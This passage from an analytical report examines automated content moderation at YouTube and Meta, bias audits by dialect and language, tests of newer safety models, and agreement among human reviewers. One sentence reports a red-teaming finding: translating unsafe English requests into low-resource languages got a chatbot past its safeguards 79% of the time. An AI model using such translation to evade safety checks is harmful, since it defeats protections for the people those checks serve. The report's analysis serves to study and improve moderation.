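| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
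| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 49% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Uploaders appealed about the same share of removals as before, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed. If the first quarter's pattern had continued, there would have been about 160,000 fewer appeals and 120,000 fewer reinstatements. Roughly three-quarters of the additional appeals therefore succeeded, which suggests the additional removals included a much larger share of mistakes than earlier removals had. This estimate is rough because some reinstatements in each quarter result from appeals filed in the previous quarter, and YouTube had warned that appeals would take longer.

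YouTube also stopped issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it had very high confidence that they broke the rules. This gave uploaders less reason to appeal, so the steady appeal rate may hide an even larger rise in mistakes. The number of channels YouTube removed stayed at about 2 million. This is weak evidence that the change protected ordinary uploaders, because YouTube removed more than 90% of those channels for spam, scams or misleading content.

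The purpose of the change was to catch more violations, but none of these figures shows how many more YouTube caught. People may also have uploaded different videos during lockdown, and the number of removals can change greatly for other reasons. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022* (2022) reports a little over 4.4 million removals two years later, well below the level before the pandemic. Other large platforms can't be used for comparison, because Facebook and Twitter also began relying more on software that spring. Michigan Public (2020) reported that both companies warned of the consequences. Mark Zuckerberg expected Facebook's moderation to be "a little less effective" for a while.

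By September, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines had been less precise than people. He thought human judgement mattered most for hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation.

### Meta lowers its thresholds during a war

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. In the first three days, Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items, which UPI (2023) reported was over seven times its usual daily rate. Meta also lowered the scores at which its classifiers removed content from Israel and Gaza under its policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying.

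Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Meta cut its confidence threshold for offensive content on Instagram from 80% to 40%. Violent content kept appearing from Palestinian areas, so Meta cut the threshold there to 25%. A spokesperson said that more Palestinian comments broke the rules and that Meta needed the lower threshold to match its results elsewhere.

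Under the cost rule for thresholds, a rise in violations doesn't by itself justify removing less certain cases, but it can make a comment with a given score more likely to break the rules than before. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities before the attack, so that 80% meant odds of 4 to 1 and 40% meant odds of 2 to 3. If the odds that any given comment was hostile then rose sixfold, a comment scoring 40% would have been as likely to break the rules as one scoring 80% before. Justifying the cut in the threshold to 25% in the same way would take a twelvefold rise in the odds.

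This argument assumes that permitted comments looked the same as before, which is unlikely in a war, when many more people write about killings or post flags in sympathy. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) describes hidden comments that appeared to be permitted, though it could not establish whether the lower threshold was responsible. Meta said it hid the flag only in certain "offensive" contexts.

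The Oversight Board examined two videos from this period in its first expedited decisions. The first, in *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023), showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza City. The caption condemned the attack and tagged news and human rights organisations. Without human review of either decision, Meta's software removed the video from Instagram under a rule against showing internal organs, then rejected the user's appeal because a classifier gave "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules.

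After the Board selected the case, Meta said it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs. Even if it did, Meta thought the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness. The Board thought the lower threshold may have made the mistake more likely, but if the classifier's confidence really was high, the video might have come down at the old threshold too. Meta's use of a classifier score to decide an appeal against a classifier's decision was a clearer failure. The software also appeared unable to choose a warning screen based on the caption, so a more accurate score for graphic violence would not have solved the problem.

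In the other case, the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* (2023), the software applied the rule correctly. A Facebook user posted a video of a woman pleading with her kidnappers on 7 October, with a caption urging people to understand the horror of the attack. Meta banned footage showing identifiable victims at the moment of a terrorist attack, even in posts that condemned the attack. It had put a copy of this video in a hash bank, so its software removed the post automatically. The user did not receive a strike.

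The reasons people shared such videos then changed. Hostages' families were using them to campaign for the hostages' release, and others were using them to answer claims that the attack had not happened. On about 20 October, Meta began allowing the videos behind a warning screen, but only from accounts on its "cross-check" list, which guarantees extra human review. It extended the exception to everyone on 16 November, for new posts only, and announced it on 5 December. The Board accepted a staged change in principle but found this one too slow, and objected that it gave selected users more permissive rules.

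Meta waived strikes for automatic removals based on hash banks. The Board's decisions do not mention a similar waiver for removals based on classifier scores, where the lower thresholds made mistakes more likely. Meta called the lower thresholds temporary but had not returned them to their earlier levels by 11 December, two months after the attack. Meta accepted both rulings, but The Daily Beast's *Meta Oversight Board Reverses Decision to Take Down 2 Israel-Hamas Videos* reports that Meta planned no concrete policy changes to its automated system.

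### Meta cuts back automated enforcement

In January 2025, Meta began to automate less. It kept searching for illegal content and severe violations, but would rely more on user reports to find less severe ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the change to mistaken removals. In December 2024, the company was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one to two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks.

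Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers additional signals, raised the thresholds for removal, and required several layers of review for some removals. Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by half by the end of March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the fall at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

Social Media Today objected that a company will inevitably make fewer mistakes if it enforces its rules less. Meta did remove less content. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million items for hateful content in the first quarter, the fewest since 2018, and that spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million. It also notes that Meta did not explain how it calculated the fall in mistakes.

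A rough calculation supports the objection. Suppose 15% of removals were mistakes before the change and 10% afterwards, in line with the worldwide precision that Meta later published. If Meta had made as many removals as before, mistakes would have fallen by only a third. A 75% fall would also have required about 62% fewer removals. Precision in the United States may have improved more than the worldwide average, in which case the drop in removals would explain less of the fall in mistakes. Meta could settle this by publishing precision and the number of removals for the United States before and after the change.

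Meta described prevalence as largely unchanged, with two exceptions on Facebook in the first quarter. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, an increase of roughly 40%, though only about 250 more views in every million. Meta attributed this partly to more people sharing such content and partly to its own efforts to reduce mistakes. When prevalence rose again in the second quarter, Meta attributed it to those efforts and said it had taken steps to limit the increase. Meta's explanation is the best evidence that the change increased users' exposure to harmful content, because the company had no obvious reason to blame its own policy. Later increases are harder to interpret because Meta also changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples.

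Proactive detection, the share of violations that Meta found before anyone reported them, fell by 12% for bullying and 7% for hateful conduct, according to Social Media Today. This means that people had to see and report a larger share of the violations Meta acted on. The fall doesn't show that Meta's software got worse, because Meta intended to rely more on reports.

Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules in January, permitting some attacks on immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had previously banned. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count towards prevalence, so measured prevalence could stay level even if users saw more of what Meta previously classed as hate speech. The EFF welcomed, in theory, less reliance on automated flagging but condemned the looser rules.

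The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, predicted in early 2025 that the changes could lead to 277 million more harmful posts a year. In June 2026 it published counts of actual comments. Abusive comments to members of Congress on Facebook had tripled and violent threats had quadrupled, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). This is consistent with the much smaller rise in Meta's own figures, because a large increase in abuse of a few hundred politicians would barely affect a share of all views. CCDH's figures can't isolate the effect of automation either. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* says the researchers also pointed to the looser rules and to users seeing more political content.

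### Separating the effects of machines and thresholds

| | YouTube, 2020 | Meta, 2023 | Meta, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Much less | Too little for the surge in content | More layers for some removals |
| Confidence needed for automatic removal | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Other changes | Lockdown | War, and temporary rules on hostage videos | Looser hate speech rules, and some classifiers switched off |

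YouTube's removal threshold changed along with its use of human reviewers, so its experience doesn't isolate the difference between machines and reviewers, although people often cite it as a test of that. Suppose a platform's software flags 1,000 videos, 600 of which break the rules. If reviewers judge every video correctly, the platform removes those 600 and no others. If the reviewers leave and the platform removes everything the software flags, it wrongly removes 400 videos. If it removes only the 300 videos with the highest scores, it may wrongly remove almost none, but it leaves at least 300 violations online. The software is the same in all three cases. Without reviewers to judge the doubtful videos, the platform has to choose a single threshold for removing them or leaving them up.

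Now suppose the platform also lowers the score at which the software flags a video, as YouTube may have done for extremism. The software flags 2,000 videos, of which 700 break the rules, and the platform removes all 2,000. It makes 1,300 mistakes, 400 because the reviewers are gone and 900 because of the lower threshold, and catches 100 more violations. YouTube's published totals combine the two effects and can't be separated.

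The 2020 figures are therefore a poor forecast of what will happen as Meta replaces reviewers with more advanced AI. YouTube dropped the second check on many videos without replacing it, whereas an AI judge that examined each flagged video would be a second check. If the judge cleared 300 of the 400 permitted videos in the first example and confirmed 570 of the 600 violations, 85% of removals would be correct, compared with 60% with no second check. The 2020 figures don't show whether a real judge would do that well.

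### What a platform can copy

A platform that introduces an AI judge can avoid much of this confusion by changing one thing at a time. It could first replace the reviewers with the judge at the existing threshold, then measure the result before changing the threshold. To change both at once, it needs four groups of content, one for each combination of reviewer or judge and old or new threshold.

Meta first applied its exception for hostage videos to accounts on the cross-check list. These accounts received extra human review, so their results could not have predicted how the exception would work for everyone else. Choosing the first group at random avoids this problem and doesn't favour prominent users. It also provides a comparison group, which none of the three changes had. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials of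 this kind with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor.

Detecting a serious loss of precision doesn't require large groups. If reviewers label 1,000 removals from each group, without knowing which group each came from, and find precision of 90% in one and 85% in the other, the five-point difference has a margin of error of about three points. Missed violations are so rare that measuring them takes far more labels.

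Choosing individual posts at random can still give misleading results, because moderation affects what people write next. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) found that when Facebook's software deleted a comment, its author broke the rules less often afterwards. Other participants also broke them less often in shorter threads. Hiding comments had no significant effect. If a thread's comments were split between test and comparison groups, deletions in one group would change behaviour in the other, so a platform should assign whole threads or communities instead. For the most severe harms, it would be wrong to leave content up for a comparison. The platform can instead record the judge's verdicts while reviewers continue to make the decisions.

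In an emergency there may be no time to test a new threshold first. A platform can still set a date when the old threshold returns unless someone decides to keep the new one, and it can still have people decide appeals.

A platform can also withhold penalties, as YouTube did in 2020, until it knows how accurate the new system is. Suppose a news channel posts 100 permitted war videos in 90 days and a new judge wrongly removes 3% of such videos. If the errors are independent and nobody appeals, there is a 35% chance that the channel loses at least four videos. Under YouTube's usual rules, four removals are enough for a warning and three strikes, and the third strike ends the channel. If strikes were suspended, the channel would still lose the videos, but it could keep posting, and the platform could restore the videos later. The Oversight Board agreed that withholding strikes reduces the harm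 from mistakes, but did not think it was enough in a war, when people need to see the footage as events happen.

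## Outside audits of unequal error

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 videos and 100 of the removals are mistakes, so precision is 90%. If speakers of one dialect posted 100 of the removed videos, and 50 of those removals were mistakes, precision is 50% for them and 94% for everyone else. Platforms rarely publish such breakdowns, so most of the evidence comes from outsiders. Since they can't draw a random sample of a platform's decisions, they run their own test material through the software, obtain internal documents, or check whether particular videos are still online.

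### Tests that change one feature

In 2019, a group of YouTube creators uploaded test videos to find out which words in a title led the site's software to withhold advertising. They reported that some videos with "gay" or "lesbian" in the title lost advertising and regained it when they replaced the word. The rest of the video stayed the same, so the word was probably the cause. YouTube denied having a list of LGBTQ terms that triggered the decision, but a trained classifier can learn such an association without a list. The creators chose the titles themselves, so we can't infer from their results how often this happened to ordinary videos. They also tested only advertising decisions, and YouTube may use quite different thresholds for removals.

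Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann used a similar method for images in the Guardian in 2023. They ran photographs through commercial classifiers and found that the software often rated women as more sexually suggestive, or "racy", than men in comparable pictures. In one test, a bare-chested man's score rose sharply when he put on a bra. This is good evidence that the classifier associated women's clothing with sex, but the journalists picked the photographs, and a high score leads to removal only if it exceeds the platform's threshold.

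*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity (2024)* tested three classifiers on a larger collection, made up of paintings and other artworks that show nudity. Two of the classifiers wrongly flagged works depicting women significantly more often than works depicting men. However, the works weren't matched pairs, and artists may have painted nude women in more sexual poses.

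*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises the best-known research on dialect, a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who trained classifiers on widely used collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. This comparison has the same weakness, because the tweets in the two dialects were different and some of the gap could reflect what people wrote about. Sap and colleagues avoided that weakness in an experiment with the people who label tweets. When labellers were told which dialect a tweet was probably in, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The words hadn't changed, so at least part of the problem was in the labels that the classifiers learned from.

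Other researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. In 2019, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five classifiers predicted abuse more often in African American English. In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues found that a popular toxicity-scoring service rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults to cope with hostility, and the service scored the insults without that context.

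### Arabic and Hebrew at Meta

During the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021, many users complained that Meta was suppressing Palestinian posts. The Oversight Board called for an independent review, and Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR, which published its findings in September 2022. BSR interviewed staff and affected users, and examined internal data and individual cases.

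BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and probably missed more violations in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the violence. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. The number of cases rose up to tenfold on peak days. Users received strikes for posts that Meta had wrongly removed. These strikes made their later posts harder to find, and stayed in place unless the users appealed.

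BSR found several unintentional biases at Meta, some as simple as a bad list entry, but no sign that anyone there intended to favour one side. In one case, a worker at an outsourcing company copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and Meta consequently hid #AlAqsa from search. People were using it for posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

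BSR published no error rates because it did not consider Meta's data good enough for detailed release. No one knew either how much Arabic or Hebrew content from the region broke the rules. If Arabic speakers posted five times as much about the fighting, they would have had five times as many wrong removals per person even if Meta's systems were equally accurate in both languages. But different posting habits can't explain why Meta had a classifier for only one of the languages.

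A much-quoted error rate comes from internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen took from Facebook. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story, reports that moderators "flag inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77 percent of the time". In EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), York and McSherry instead attribute the errors to algorithms, which they say incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time.

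Both sentences most likely mean that 77% of the Arabic posts removed as terrorist content were harmless, a precision of 23%. Neither can mean that Facebook removed 77% of all harmless Arabic posts, since Arabic was its third most common language and people could plainly still use it there. If Facebook removed 1,000 of every million Arabic posts as terrorist content, 770 of those removals would be wrong, or under 0.1% of all Arabic posts. That precision would still be terrible, but it is very different from a false positive rate of 77%. Without the original definition and sample, the 77% figure is a poor baseline for judging later systems. The same documents record that Facebook found nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed were wrong. Like any reversal rate, that figure is weak evidence about the removals nobody appealed.

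Meta has since acted on some of BSR's advice. In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) reported that since November 2024 it has detected the dialect of Arabic posts and prioritised them for moderators likely to understand it. The company expects this to reduce errors but gives no before-and-after figures. The system depends on having those moderators, and Meta now plans to use fewer outside ones. Meta also declined to track how much hateful content targets each protected group, citing limited resources, so it can't report whether it misses more hatred against some groups than others.

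### War footage that is also evidence

Some removals are correct under a platform's rules and still destroy valuable evidence. If a militia films an execution and posts it as propaganda, the video breaks the rules of every large platform. But it may also show the killer's face and where the killing happened. The caption can't be used to separate propaganda from evidence, because the person who posted the video may be the criminal.

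Human Rights Watch checked the social media posts it had cited as evidence in its reports and found in 2020 that about 11% were no longer available. The posts were not chosen to represent war footage in general, and a missing post may have been deleted by its uploader rather than removed by the platform. The Syrian Archive, which saves copies of Syrian war footage, can make similar comparisons with its own collection. In a 2019 joint paper, EFF, Syrian Archive and Witness examined how rules against extremist content, and the software that enforces them, affect the documentation of human rights abuses.

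These studies can count only footage that somebody saved or cited before it disappeared. As York and McSherry note, Human Rights Watch warned that "there is no way of knowing" how much potential evidence is vanishing unnoticed. Faster automated removal makes the problem worse. Most of the videos TikTok's automation removed in 2024 had no views, so no archivist could have copied them. An archive study might therefore record fewer losses after a platform speeds up its removals, even if more evidence is disappearing.

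A more accurate AI judge would not fix this, because an estimate of precision would count the removals as correct. A platform can instead hide a video from the public and keep a copy. BSR recommended that Meta develop ways to store material that victims might need later, even where no law requires it.

### What newer models get wrong

Many of the older results came from classifiers that had learned to associate particular words with abuse. A model that can read a whole post in context should do better, and in recent tests it sometimes does.

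Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs, replies to hate speech, and posts about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed implicit hate, which insults a group without using slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) similarly found that language models struggled to recognise implicit racial and gender bias.

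Sabadin and colleagues tested whether more capable models narrow the gap between languages. They used sentences that native speakers had written or checked in eleven languages. Some were implicitly hateful, and others were harmless but resembled hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to reject it. The systems they tested included two sizes of Qwen3Guard, a safety model whose developers report coverage of 119 languages, and PolyGuard, which was trained on 17 languages, including all eleven in the test.

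The table shows how often each model gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one. Guessing would score 0.50. The figures for people average their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones, which is comparable to the models' scores.

| Language | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
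| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger models were much better in nine of the languages but barely better than guessing in Arabic and Hindi. The gap between the best and worst languages therefore grew as the models improved. At its normal setting, the large Qwen3Guard missed 9% of implicit hate in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi. It also wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, so auditors who counted only wrong removals would have concluded that it treated Hindi speakers best.

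In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the hateful ones, compared with under 1% in English. Moving its threshold in either direction would therefore make one of these two errors more common.

Some difference between the best and worst languages will appear by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a model has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and a tester uses 100 cases per language, the best and worst measured rates will typically be 9 points apart. The share of hateful sentences that the large Qwen3Guard missed differed by 69 points between its best and worst languages. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 24 points, because the sentences came from few templates. Differences in how often the model flagged harmless sentences were no larger than chance would produce.

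These models were built to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts, and none is a leading general-purpose model. The sentences are also artificial and deliberately difficult, so PolyGuard would flag far fewer than 69% of ordinary Arabic posts. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in showing that existing tools fall short. They published their code and results for others to check.

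Newer models still misjudge reclaimed slurs, though perhaps less often. On an English test from 2021, four older systems wrongly flagged between 60% and 82% of harmless uses. The small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% on the same kind of sentence. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight models on 300 posts, some real and some invented, that each contained one of three slurs. The posts came from a collection introduced in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), and at least five members of the relevant community had labelled each one as reclaimed or derogatory. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two models did better, and only after the researchers gave them fuller definitions. WildGuard, one of the eight, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

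The models did worst on the slur reclaimed in Black communities, where nearly all of them agreed with the labellers less often than chance. This resembles the older findings on African American English, although three words with 100 posts each are too few to establish a general pattern. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now well out of date. The labellers were asked to assume that each post's author belonged to the group. A moderator often can't know that, so some of these posts may be impossible to judge from the text alone.

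The evidence on dialect itself is less direct. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models (2026)* had models rate the writers of paired tweets on 12 traits. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in African American English and the other in standard American English. Because the topic was the same in both, this design removes the main doubt about the 2019 comparison. The bias was stronger when a model saw both tweets together. The study measured ratings of writers rather than decisions to remove posts, but a platform that has an AI judge rank posts against one another should test whether dialect affects the order.

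At least one gap has reversed, with models judging privileged speakers more harshly. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor (2026)* kept jokes the same and changed who was telling them and to whom. Models refused jokes told by members of privileged groups up to 67.5% more often and rated them up to 1.5 points more harmful to society on a five-point scale. Some of this may be deliberate, because a joke about a minority can mean something different when an outsider tells it. But a judge that behaved this way would violate a written policy that treats all speakers alike.

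None of these newer tests used video or compared people with different skin tones, so it is too early to conclude that multimodal models have closed the gap in how software treats women's bodies, or that they treat dark and light skin equally. A platform could test this by filming the same scene with different actors. Editing one actor's skin tone would be cheaper and would match the scenes more closely, but the model might react to traces of the editing.

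### Meta's claim to cover 98% of people online

When Meta announced its more advanced enforcement systems in March 2026, it said they could work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. That is a percentage of people rather than languages, so the systems could leave out many small languages. If six billion people are online, the other 2% is 120 million people. The figure also doesn't measure how well the systems work. Meta published several encouraging early results alongside it, but none by language.

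Official support for a language does not guarantee accuracy in it. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard both officially cover Arabic and Hindi, but both performed close to chance on the hardest sentences. Meta's systems may be far better, but nobody outside the company has published a test of them by language. The closest data Meta has released is the share of automated removals it reversed in each EU language. Those figures varied widely, but they predate the announcement and depend on who appeals.

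Measuring accuracy properly would be manageable for a company of Meta's size. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that about 200 cases are enough to detect a language with an error rate of 20% when the others' is 10%, and about 800 to detect one with a rate of 15%. With 800 cases per language for each type of error, testing 80 languages for wrong removals and missed violations would take 128,000 labelled items per policy. Pinterest's AI labeller, at its fastest, could label that many in two days, but Meta would need native speakers because an AI labeller is likely to be weakest in the same languages as the judge.

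### Labels, missing data and policy wording

Unequal error can start with the people who label the examples. In a 2022 study that Sabadin and colleagues describe, labellers with more racist beliefs tended to rate attacks on Black people as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would wrongly remove Black users' posts and leave up abuse against them. Checking that labellers agree helps only a little, as New America's *The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation* points out, because it can't correct a view that most of them share. An AI judge doesn't need labelled examples of each violation, but it learned from text that people wrote, and testers who check it against prejudiced labels can miss its mistakes.

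Missing data mostly causes missed violations. According to MPR News, Facebook had no list of slurs used in Afghanistan, so it couldn't build filters for the worst posts there. In the Philippines, its engineers struggled to find reports of abuse by employers because the company couldn't flag words in Tagalog. A model that knows some Tagalog is clearly better than nothing, but developers often fill gaps in safety training by machine-translating English examples, which don't contain the insults people actually use in another language or the way they spell them. The keyword list that Sabadin and colleagues tested had Hindi entries only in the Devanagari script, so it found none of the hate written in Latin letters, even though much informal Hindi is written that way.

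The shortage of training data in some languages also affects output filters. In 2023, Yong and colleagues translated unsafe English requests into languages with little training data, and the share that got past a leading chatbot's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. That chatbot is long out of date, but the test is easy to repeat on a new one.

Policy wording matters more for an AI judge than for a classifier, because the judge works directly from the policy's text. *What Majority Labels Hide (2026)* tested models on detecting sexism in several Arabic dialects and found that a broader definition of sexism produced more false positives. GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent general model, could flag religious discussion of modesty and neutral debate about gender roles, while smaller models trained on labelled examples tended to miss sexism phrased as advice or praise. English instructions gave better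 results than Arabic ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, even for models designed for Arabic.

More careful wording has limits too. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, four models improved and two got worse. For ShieldGemma, one of the four that improved, they added a sentence stating that reclaimed language is allowed. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the sentence made the model more lenient towards real abuse. The models' explanations changed more than their decisions. The explanations began to repeat the words of the definitions whichever way the models decided, so a platform can't assume that a judge has applied a rule just because its explanation quotes the rule.

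Sometimes the rule itself is unequal. Meta bans praise of organisations on a list that draws on US designations of terrorist groups, which focus disproportionately on Muslim organisations. Hamas, which governed Gaza, is on the list, and BSR found that the policy made no exception for praising a listed group's work in government. People in Gaza could therefore break the rule with political comments that Meta allowed almost everywhere else, and they faced especially heavy penalties for it. Because more of their posts broke the rule, even a judge with the same precision and recall for everyone would have had a higher false positive rate for them. Even a perfectly accurate judge would have silenced them more than other users.

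## Human reviewers and multimodal models on the same task

Researchers usually score a moderation model against the verdicts of trained people. If two trained people disagree on a tenth of the videos, a model that disagrees with one of them just as often may be no worse than a second reviewer. A fair comparison therefore has to test the reviewers too.

### How often trained reviewers agree

Reviewers sometimes agree by luck. Two people who each label 40% of videos as hateful at random would agree on 52% of them (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). Researchers therefore often report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

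κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict.

For *HateMM*, Das, Raj and colleagues (2023) trained four students to label 1,083 videos from BitChute, a video site with little moderation, under guidelines based on YouTube's hate speech policy. Two people watched each video in full, and their kappa was 0.625. Since 39.8% of the videos were ultimately labeled hateful, this kappa implies that the two agreed on about 82% of all the videos. An expert decided the other 195 or so.

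The best classifier that Das and colleagues trained on the videos matched the final labels 80% of the time. A typical annotator would have matched them about 91% of the time, on the 82% of videos where both annotators agreed and on half of the rest. The classifier was therefore further below the annotators than their 82% agreement rate suggests. Someone who took no part in the labelling would probably score lower than 91%, because the annotators' own verdicts helped to determine the labels.

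Professional moderators don't necessarily agree with each other more often than other reviewers do. Wykop.pl, a Polish social site, trains moderators from among its users and has five of them judge each reported item. *BAN-PL* (2023) found a kappa of 0.59 for these moderators, lower than expected given their shared training, although in their everyday work they can also see the context of a post. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) reports 0.60 for three people sorting videos into categories such as suitable, disturbing and restricted, and 0.69 for the two experienced researchers among them. All three disagreed on 4% of the videos, which the researchers left out of the final dataset. Excluding such videos is common, and it makes the dataset an easier test for any model evaluated on it later.

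High raw agreement among a platform's reviewers can hide serious disagreement about rare violations. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed more than 97% of the time when labeling tweets for scams and for adult content. Yet the average kappa across languages, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.71 for adult content and only 0.25 for scams. Suppose two annotators each label 20 of 1,000 tweets as scams, but only five tweets get that label from both. They agree on 970 of the 1,000 tweets, but their kappa is about 0.23.

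Written rules help annotators agree. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judging Arabic Facebook posts about the Palestine-Israel conflict had a kappa of 0.52 when they applied Facebook's rules and 0.37 when they gave their own opinions. The rules may also need refining. Two annotators in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) initially disagreed about 31 posts in a random sample from the social network Bluesky. They resolved 21 of these through discussion and refined the guidelines as they did so. Most of the study's disagreements concerned rude, intolerant or threatening posts. The annotators agreed about every post in a group chosen as safe but disagreed about 163 in a group that Bluesky had moderated. The judge in a cascade mostly receives difficult posts, so agreement on ordinary posts is a poor measure of how reliable its reference labels are.

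*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) argues that training reviewers to agree also removes meaningful differences in how people interpret speech. Platforms still have good reason to train reviewers, because they need consistent decisions. But a high kappa after training shows that reviewers apply the same interpretation, which may differ from how the affected users read the post.

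### Time limits and the strain of the work

The annotators for HateMM took about twice a video's length to label it, presumably in part because they also marked which sections were hateful. At that pace, one person could label 24 ten-minute videos in an eight-hour day without a break.

Commercial reviewers have less time. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes how reviewers at Google choose which parts of a long video to watch. They can miss brief violations, and two reviewers who watch different parts may reach different verdicts even if they agree about the policy. Google's expert reviewers, who have no fixed productivity targets, make better decisions. They are also more experienced, so the comparison can't show how much the extra time helps. To find out, a platform would have to randomly assign the same reviewers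 different time limits.

The material also harms some of the people who watch it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes moderators who often have to screen thousands of graphic images or videos a day, which directly affects how distressed they are. By contrast, Das and colleagues limited their annotators to ten videos a day, advised a break of at least ten minutes after each one, and met them regularly to check on their mental health.

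Surveys can't easily measure how much of moderators' distress comes from the work. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* surveyed 160 of roughly 200 moderators at one company about psychological distress, secondary trauma (harm from exposure to other people's suffering) and wellbeing. The response rate was high, but a survey of current staff leaves out anyone who quit because the work was unbearable. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months, but they were also using a psychological support programme, and the effects of the work can't be separated from those of the programme without a comparison group.

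An AI judge that handled the obvious violations would spare reviewers much of this footage. But the videos left for them might be worse on average if the platform sends people the most severe and doubtful cases. Some people would still have to watch violating videos to label them for testing the judge.

### Reviewers with suggestions from a model

A model can help people review long videos by showing them where to look. Deodhar and colleagues trained models on violations that Google's reviewers had marked, then displayed the models' predictions as hints. The first design had a line graph under the video for each of seven policies, and reviewers could jump to the peaks. A later design covered 18 policies and marked suspect segments on the timeline, which reviewers could accept or reject. The researchers set the models to catch as many violations as possible while keeping at least 40% of the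 hints correct, and relied on reviewers to reject the incorrect ones.

Two ordinary reviewers and one expert independently judged each test video. The researchers treated the expert's decision as correct and measured how the hints changed the ordinary reviewers' precision and recall.

| Change in design | Videos tested | Relative change in precision | Relative change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
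| From no hints to line graphs | 3,456 from ordinary traffic | +9.8% | +1.4% |
| From line graphs to graphs and marked segments | 2,914 from ordinary traffic | +10.0% | +5.6% |
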